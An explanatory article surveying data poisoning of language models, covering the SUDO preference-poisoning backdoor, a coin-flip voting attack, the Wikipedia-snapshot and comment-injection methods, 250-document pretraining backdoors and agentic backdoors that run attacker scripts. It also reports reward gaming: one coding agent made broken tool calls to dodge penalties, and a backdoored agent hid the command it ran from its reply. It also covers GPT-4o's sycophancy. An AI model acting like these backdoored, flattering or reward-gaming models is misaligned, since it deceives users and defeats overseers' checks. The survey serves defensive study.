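Developers can also reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to one prompt, as essentially robust to poisoned preferences because a fixed rule scores the answers. But GRPO loses that protection when the scores come from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta used a version of GRPO with such a model for the characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For most of what people ask those characters, there is no rule to check the answers against.

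### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft's Tay is the famous case of the public corrupting a chatbot, but a doubtful example of poisoning. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft suspended the account after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

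The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the offensive tweets were text that people had asked Tay to repeat, while others were Tay's own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes parroting that later gave way to original messages. Tay did not need to learn anything to repeat text on request. The original tweets might have come from learning, but Tay might also have picked up the tone of the current conversation or of its pre-release training text.

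Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but did not disclose the vulnerability. It is therefore unknown how much of Tay's misbehaviour was repetition of users' messages and how much was learned from them. The incident shows that strangers will organise to make a chatbot misbehave, but it is weak evidence about how their messages affect a model's weights.

### A backdoor from a paid annotator

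Rando and Tramèr consider an attacker who is one of the people paid to write prompts and compare answers. The attacker writes requests for harmful content, adds the word SUDO as a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If this works, anyone who adds SUDO to a request can get the finished chatbot to help with anything.

The researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to poison. With false labels on 212 comparisons (0.5%), the smaller reward model preferred the safe answer only 42.5% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, down from 73%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%.

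Planting a backdoor in the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had mislabelled around 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. In the last step of training, the attacker no longer labels answers, and the chatbot must produce harmful ones by chance before the reward model can reward them. More prompts with the trigger give it more chances. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this training tolerates some false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

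A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the developer trained for two rounds instead of one, or if the attacker targeted a single topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor was of limited use for other topics.

An outsider may need even more than 5%, because the simulated developer didn't look for false labels and reused the attacker's prompts in the last step. The annotator also compared answers from a model that hadn't yet had safety training. A released chatbot would probably refuse most of these requests, so a member of the public would have no harmful answer to upvote.

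### Upvoting one side of a coin flip

Refusals are less of an obstacle if the attacker wants to spread a false but harmless-looking claim. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only a text box and the voting buttons, like any ordinary user. The attacker tells the chatbot to flip a coin and to give one answer for heads and another for tails. In one example, the chatbot is to reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples if the coin lands heads, and that a wag is not a recognised species if it lands tails. The attacker upvotes the first reply and downvotes the second.

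In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the question "What is a Wag?" This ties the planted answer to a question that other people might ask in prompts that don't involve a coin.

Why flip a coin, when the attacker could just tell the chatbot what to say? A simplified calculation shows the reason. Suppose only two answers are possible and the chatbot gives the planted one with probability p. An upvote on the planted answer pushes the model toward it with a force proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to rise. A downvote on the other answer pushes with a force proportional to p. The average push per vote is then

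p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This value is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At p = 0.95 it is 0.095, so an attacker who dictated the answer would need about five times as many votes as at p = 0.5. An attacker would also need about five times as many at p = 0.05, where the chatbot rarely says what the attacker wants to upvote.

The coin doesn't have to be fair for the attack to work. Of the two small open models in the study, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the planted answer 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. Even Zephyr's rate yields 87% of the maximum push in this calculation. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, so the prompt also works on a much stronger model, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on any votes.

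### What 200 votes changed

In the main experiments, the researchers tuned Zephyr with KTO on 1,800 examples from a public collection of ordinary preferences and 200 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example represents one vote. They then asked the model questions without the coin flip, either asking it to choose between a true and a planted answer or letting it answer freely.

| What the attacker planted | Planted answer chosen from two options | Planted content in free answers |
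|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 65%, up from 5% | little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The false news included claims that Apple had cancelled the iPhone 17 and that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. The insecure code was a Python request with the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's identity, so someone could intercept the connection. The model's score on a short general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments.

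The free-form answers matter more than the choices, since people rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements. The choice test also closely resembles the attack prompt, which offers two statements too. For invented animals and false news, the model went back to its old answers when answering freely, even after training with up to 2,000 poisoned votes. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16% of the time.

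For comparison, Hillel and colleagues also put false answers directly into the training data as approved replies, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then repeated the falsehood in 93% of its free answers. So not letting users write the chatbot's answers seems to be good protection against planted facts.

It protects much less against insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favour something it can already do than to train it to treat a new animal as real. If so, the worst risk from voting is that it brings out bad behaviour the model has already learned. A programmer might also miss one unsafe setting in working code more easily than a false claim about the stock market.

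The number of poisoned votes seemed to matter more than their share of the data. In the choice test on false news, the attack with 100 poisoned votes still succeeded 73% of the time when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples. Other researchers have reported a similar pattern for documents planted in pretraining data. But the untouched model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, and 10,000 examples is far less feedback than a large company collects. The result therefore doesn't establish that 100 votes are enough against a product with millions of voters.

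The training method also made a big difference. With DPO instead of KTO, the planted facts turned up in about 11% of choices and 5% of free answers. The effect on the choice test was far smaller than under KTO, although the paper describes the two methods' effects as comparable. The result shows that DPO is vulnerable, but not that it is as vulnerable as KTO.

In these experiments, a script assembled the training sets and assigned the votes without any real users, and the researchers tuned small models that they ran themselves. A company could also filter out near-duplicate prompts, which could delete most of the poisoned ones because they are near-copies of each other. If it capped votes at ten per account, like the contribution limits that Google's Bursztein recommends for spam reports, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast 200 votes. Using votes as one signal among several would further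 dilute the attacker's votes.

Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and they told major providers about the attack. Their claim that a single user could change a model for everyone is plausible if a developer trains directly on raw votes, but they have not shown it for any product.

### A bad update with no attacker

In April 2025, honest user feedback helped make GPT-4o, the model behind one of the world's most widely used chatbots, noticeably more sycophantic. After OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April, the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

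OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, such as those to how the model used memory and newer data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so how much of the shift came from the ratings is uncertain. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

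A new signal can reverse a model's behaviour even when every user votes honestly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

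The users rate the answers the same way in both rows, but training begins to favour flattery once the developer gives their ratings slightly more weight.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training, and people who enjoy flattery will reward it in both the trial and the training. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when users' reactions look positive.

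Meta found similar distortions. Its engineers trained models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up, but Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after a final answer, so the ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the ratings also rewarded pleasantries.

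### Telling an attack from honest taste

A company that finds its chatbot getting worse may not be able to tell whether someone attacked it, because single votes reveal very little. In one test at Meta, a trained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only 59% of the time, and with verdicts that three annotators shared 71% of the time. If honest people disagree this often, a vote for a worse answer isn't suspicious.

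According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), preference data is unreliable even without an attacker because comparisons can be difficult, experts are scarce, and annotators differ from each other in systematic ways. The paper also points out that work on this unreliability usually assumes random errors, while an attacker picks which comparisons to corrupt. Random errors mostly cancel out in a large collection, but a widely shared taste for flattery and a poisoning campaign each push the data consistently in one direction, so a defender who looks for such a push will find both.

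Checking which accounts the votes come from may help more. The webmail study described earlier found attackers by grouping accounts that behaved alike, and a company could look for accounts that vote mainly on one subject or keep writing coin-flip prompts. But this could also flag sincere users, since fans of a phone maker or supporters of a politician might all upvote praise for their favourite without coordinating or intending to deceive anyone.

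A defender can also compare users' preferences with those of a trusted group, which will sometimes reveal a problem but not its cause. Meta accidentally tested this with the twelfth version of its model. The new version beat the old one 70.7% of the time on the reward-model score based on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on the score based on internal conversations. After release, a measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9%. The engineers blamed excessive optimisation against the reward model, and now treat a large gap between the two scores, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. A voting campaign could produce the same kind of gap.

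The right response depends on the cause. Removing accounts makes sense after an attack, but it would not have fixed GPT-4o, where OpenAI needed to change how much the ratings counted. A company can check facts and code directly without knowing why users voted as they did, since `verify=False` is unsafe whoever votes for it. It often can't check tone or advice this way.

The GPT-4o problem was also unusually easy to see because it affected conversations on many subjects, yet it still got through OpenAI's tests. A planted claim about one small company would appear only when somebody asked about that company, so it could stay in the model much longer than three days.

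### Training on live use in 2026

Several large products now train on what their users do. ChatGPT is further trained on people's conversations to improve it unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers or from developers who use its API.

GitHub adopted a similar policy for its coding assistant, Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained on interactions from individual subscribers and free users who have not opted out. The data can include the code they typed, the suggestions they accepted or changed, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Business accounts are exempt. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also excludes code stored in private repositories, but it allows training on snippets from sessions in which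 someone is working on that code. Before this change, GitHub used interactions from Microsoft employees, a group that outsiders can't join by opening an account.

Some companies update their models much more often than others. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Meta released eight versions of its character model in the nine months after its public launch in July 2024. The code editor Cursor updates its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, much faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that in September 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

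By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a coding agent that carries out longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the updated model. In a trial, the changes made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely.

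These products learn from what people do with the code as well as from buttons, so an attacker could try to vote by accepting bad suggestions. Cursor's simplified example of the reward for Tab makes it possible to estimate the cost. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

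0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should learn to show suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept some insecure suggestion 10% of the time, and the attacker, who always accepts it, accounts for a share s of the occasions on which it appears. Its acceptance rate is then s + 0.1(1 − s), which passes 25% once s exceeds one sixth.

An attacker is unlikely to account for a sixth of Tab's total traffic, but could account for a sixth of the suggestions for one obscure software library, for the same reason that spammers could easily shift a filter's score for a rare word. This is only a rough guide, because Cursor's real reward is more complicated and what the model learns in one situation affects its behavior in others.

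A five-hour cycle lets an attacker see quickly whether a campaign is working and adjust it. It also lets Cursor fix problems quickly. Honest users' reactions to each new version should help counteract the poisoning, much as legitimate traffic did for the poisoned intrusion detector. Those reactions would discourage code that fails, but they might not discourage insecure code that works, because many programmers would keep it.

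Cursor's reported problems came from the reward itself. The company used to discard sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded session carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad outcomes. Anyone who filters feedback for signs of poisoning could have the same problem, because a model that learns to trigger the filter can avoid bad ratings.

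Of these companies, Meta gives the most detailed account of filtering. It removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, thins out similar prompts, and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations it selects. The main reward comes from trained annotators. Meta uses predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when it picks which of several generated answers to train on. It chose this arrangement because users' signals are noisy and easy to over-optimise, but the arrangement should also weaken a voting campaign. The 3% cap is less useful against such a campaign because it applies to characters, not users, and one person could chat with many characters.

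Cursor says that it tests each new version of Composer to catch significant regressions. Those tests should reveal a general loss of skill, but they could miss a preference for one unsafe setting unless Cursor tests for it. Neither Cursor's description of Composer nor GitHub's announcement about Copilot mentions malicious feedback. The companies may have defences that they keep secret, as Google did with parts of Gmail's filter, but outsiders can't tell whether 200 coordinated votes, or 20,000, would change what these products suggest.

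## Language models trained on the open web

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, before preference tuning, from text that developers collect from the web. People can add to that text without an account with the developer, because a blog post, forum reply or recipe comment may end up in it.

For an attack to succeed, planted text must first reach the training set, which means a crawler must find the page and the developer's filters must keep it. The text must then change how the finished model behaves, despite the vast amount of other training text and the further training that follows. Most experiments test one of these steps and assume the other, so their results can seem more alarming than they are.

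### Expired domains and timed edits

Hundreds of studies had assumed that an attacker could get material into a web-scale training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two cheap ways to do it.

One way was to buy expired domains. An image dataset such as LAION-400M is a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, because sharing the images themselves raises cost, privacy and copyright problems. People who train on it download the images later. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address, though they can't change the caption. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M. This goes beyond the contamination assumption, because the attacker's image replaces one that the maintainers had already collected.

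The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

An attacker can also poison training data by editing a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot. Developers download these snapshots instead of crawling the live site, and the false text stays in the snapshot after editors have fixed the live page. Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but about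 a third of the corrections in the study took more than an hour.

The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They based these estimates on past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia themselves. They said that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

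The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, so downloaders can discard images that have changed. This completely blocks the domain attack, but it also discards many harmless images, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot so trusted editors can correct it.

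### From a comment box to the training set

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines poisoning through public comments on ordinary websites.

They started with about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted ones of about 37 words each. They then ran the pages through the tools that Dolma 3's developers had used. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set as

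P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. This table follows those attempts through each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
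|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments. An attacker can skip those pages and post only about 6,500 comments, which is easy to automate.

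An attacker might need far fewer comments. The filters judge whole pages, and planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed: 5.5% of pages with planted comments did, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original ones. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not improve significantly. The choice of page therefore seems to matter more than the wording. Since Dolma 3's filters are public, an attacker could run them first and comment only on pages that already pass. If the ratio between 5.5% and 7.2% holds for those pages, fewer than 500 comments would be enough. This wouldn't work as well against a company that keeps its filters secret.

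Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker too much. The 3.4% includes pages that show comments but don't accept them from strangers. In a larger count by the same researchers, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the overall chance falls to about 0.03%. The attacker then needs the same number of comments but has to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough places to post them.

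The estimate also leaves out moderators, spam filters and anti-bot checks. The researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, using settings that allow anonymous comments. Because they sampled pages already in Common Crawl, they also assumed that the crawler would return after the attacker had posted. The figure of 190,000 is best read as a rough guide to the scale of the task.

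Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is a larger share of Dolma 3 than all of Wikipedia. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to try to insert text into every page in Common Crawl, and each success would add only a few dozen words to someone else's page.

Developers could prevent many attacks made through comments by removing the comments before extracting a page's text, or by filtering them more strictly. But comments contain a lot of useful writing, such as corrections to articles and answers to technical questions. A developer could instead compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

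### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that poisoning through advertisements fails, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, and advertising networks use scripts to fill their slots. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

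Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the browser hides from the main one. About 6% contained readable text. Most of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions, the rest was stray code, and none came from advertisers. The embedding is meant to keep advertisements from interfering with the site, but it also protects training data. It doesn't protect against sponsored articles, which the site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

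After filtering, some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues took pages with four kinds of planted text and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

- **Claims that one brand is better than another** survived in 65% of pages.
- **Harmful answers tied to a trigger** kept the harmful content 70% of the time, but the trigger itself survived in only 7% of pages.
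- **Gibberish following a trigger** survived in 1%.
- **Questions repeated word for word after a trigger** also survived in 1%.

Paraphrasing training text removes odd strings of characters, which backdoors usually depend on, so it works well against the classic backdoor. It works much less well against plain propaganda because it keeps the meaning, and it protects only the part of the training set that the developer rewrites.

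### Two hundred and fifty documents

The target of 250 comes from the largest experiment on whether planted text in a training set changes the model trained on it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all of the two larger sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The rest, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

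The attack trained the model to write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger `<SUDO>`. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random places in the training data.

They measured success by perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a model:

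perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

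Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poison by clean data. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, because almost no ordinary page contains SUDO in angle brackets, so adding clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts the poison. For the same reason, a spammer could easily change SpamBayes's score for a rare word.

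The result is solid for this attack, but teaching a model to produce gibberish is of little use to an attacker. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules.

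In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. When the researchers then continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

In the other experiment, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered most here too, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The behaviour is clearly harmful, but the attacker had written part of the data for fine-tuning (the later training on chosen examples), which the author of a web page can't normally do.

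The 250-document result is hard to combine with the estimate for comments, though Graf and colleagues do so to conclude that 190,000 attempts would plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much planted text. A comment also has no room for several hundred random tokens, and rewriting would destroy nearly all of them anyway.

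Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, partly because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set. An attacker who can guarantee that one page will be included could make that page longer. This is a fair point about people who own websites, but it applies less to people who post comments.

### What later training removes

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers instruction-tune it by training it on examples of good answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this step, but Graf and colleagues tested whether a different kind of poison would.

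They planted short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favourable statement than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Effect after pretraining | Effect after instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
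|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left about the same bias in every model, and instruction tuning on unpoisoned data then removed more of it from the larger ones. With 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 may be chance, but the overall decline with model size is clear. If it continued to much larger models, the products people use would have little of this kind of bias left. However, that is a long extrapolation, because the largest model tested is very small by current standards.

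The figures from before instruction tuning also bear on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. Graf and colleagues kept the share constant across model sizes, so larger models were trained on more poison, but some models trained at different rates received similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 280,000 at 0.001%. The poison added 9.5 points to the first and 11.1 to the second, even though the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much clean text. This rough comparison suggests that the amount matters for opinions about well-known companies as well as for rare triggers.

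Later training does not always help, however. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor through pretraining text alone. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run a script from the attacker's address, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

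The most effective documents were ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, that mentioned the trigger and the command as if describing normal practice. They contained no sample conversations. One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. Another was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could already exist on a target's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant one.

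The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every task and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the file-path trigger worked on 13% of tasks for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The punctuation trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model. If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

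1 − (1 − p)³²

and p = 0.08 already gives 93%. The agent may therefore run the attacker's command only about one time in twelve. That would still be very serious for a company whose agents handle thousands of tasks.

Here the backdoor was stronger in larger models, and later training hardly weakened it. On the largest model, the success rate was 92% after instruction tuning and about the same after two further stages. The rate had been low before instruction tuning because the model had not yet learned to run commands as an agent, so it could not reliably run the attacker's.

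Instruction tuning removed the bias about car makers but left this backdoor in place, and the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 50 million poisoned tokens at the 0.1% rate, compared with 100 million in Hu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues' poison was more varied. They generated documents on 10,000 topics in dozens of styles, which may have taught the models a general rule instead of particular sentences, while Graf and colleagues used 40 short exchanges for each pair of companies. The clean tuning data also contained nothing that would make the agents unlearn an instruction about one kind of file path. And allowing 32 tries per task makes the test easier for the attacker to pass. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

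Hu and colleagues added their documents to a training set that other people had already filtered, so they did not test whether the documents would get in. To match their main result, an attacker would need 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The attack on the largest model still worked some of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Someone with a few websites could write that much. Rewriting might remove the unusual punctuation or alter the attacker's address, but a path containing an ordinary word is more likely to survive.

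### Campaigns to mislead AI systems

Several groups have publicly tried to poison AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls data poisoning both an act of protest and a genuine security concern. The results of these campaigns are easy to misread because many assistants search the web while answering, so a false claim may come from a page the assistant has just retrieved or from the model's weights. A tester can distinguish the two by turning off web search, repeating the question, and comparing the answers of models trained before and after the campaign.

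**Poison Fountain** started in January 2026. According to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs.

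The project targets trained weights, but Landymore reports no evidence that it has changed any or affected live search answers. The article does not establish how many sites would take part or whether AI companies can easily filter the material out.

There are good reasons to doubt that Poison Fountain would do much. The 250-document result doesn't apply, since that attack tied one behaviour to a trigger that appears almost nowhere else, while Poison Fountain tries to make a model worse at programming in general. Honest programmers have already published a great deal of buggy code, along with a great deal that works. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors but are much more vulnerable to carefully chosen ones. Developers can also run tests on code, which they can't do with an essay.

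**A Reddit group for poisoning AI** got a false claim into live AI search results. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented this as fact when people asked whether the president was dead. The summary appeared to have been corrected by the time of the article.

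The summary tool most likely found the posts through search and repeated them, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the claim. That would explain how a recent false story got into its answers and how the error could go away without a new model. The episode shows that a group of volunteers can mislead a search summary with a story most people would recognise as a joke, but it provides no evidence about trained weights.

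Changing the weights would be harder for this group. The claim is about one of the most written-about people in the world, so genuine news would constantly contradict it. An invented animal or a little-known company would be an easier target. The group has enough members to write 250 documents in an afternoon, but that number came from an attack that no other text contradicted.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it is clearly satire. It also said that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and blocked 23 million views of spam a day. The exemption makes sense for human readers, who can see the group's name, but a crawler may save a post without that context. Still, banning satire to protect AI systems would be a serious loss, and developers could instead leave the group out of their training data.

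**The Pravda network** is a large group of websites that publishes pro-Russian articles in many languages. Critics suspect it is meant for AI systems as much as for human readers. Its operators control whole sites, so they don't need to get past a comment form or a moderator. They can publish as many full-length articles as they like and repeat one claim in many versions, which is closer to Hu and colleagues' method than to a comment campaign.

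If a chatbot cites one of these sites, it has retrieved it through search. This is a problem for its users, but it isn't evidence that the network has changed the model. It would be more worrying if a chatbot repeated one of the network's claims with search turned off. Even then, the claim might have come from somewhere else, because the network often repeats stories that also appear in other pro-Russian media. Any effect on the model's weights remains a suspicion without a comparison between models trained with and without the network's articles.

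### Poisoned datasets and models for coding agents

More directly, an attacker can publish training material that developers choose to download. Many people build coding agents by fine-tuning a free model on a public dataset, or by downloading a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that someone else has tuned. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post from 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

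*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, shows how this can work. Suppose an attacker tunes a model on poisoned data and publishes it as an improved coding agent. A user then asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project where one file contains the trigger. While searching as requested, the agent also runs a command that installs the attacker's program, but its final reply mentions only the search.

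The attacker builds the poisoned examples from records of an agent doing normal work. The attacker adds the trigger to something the agent reads, such as a file, and the harmful command to the agent's next step. The training data also includes the unaltered records, so that the model learns to react to the trigger and not to files in general.

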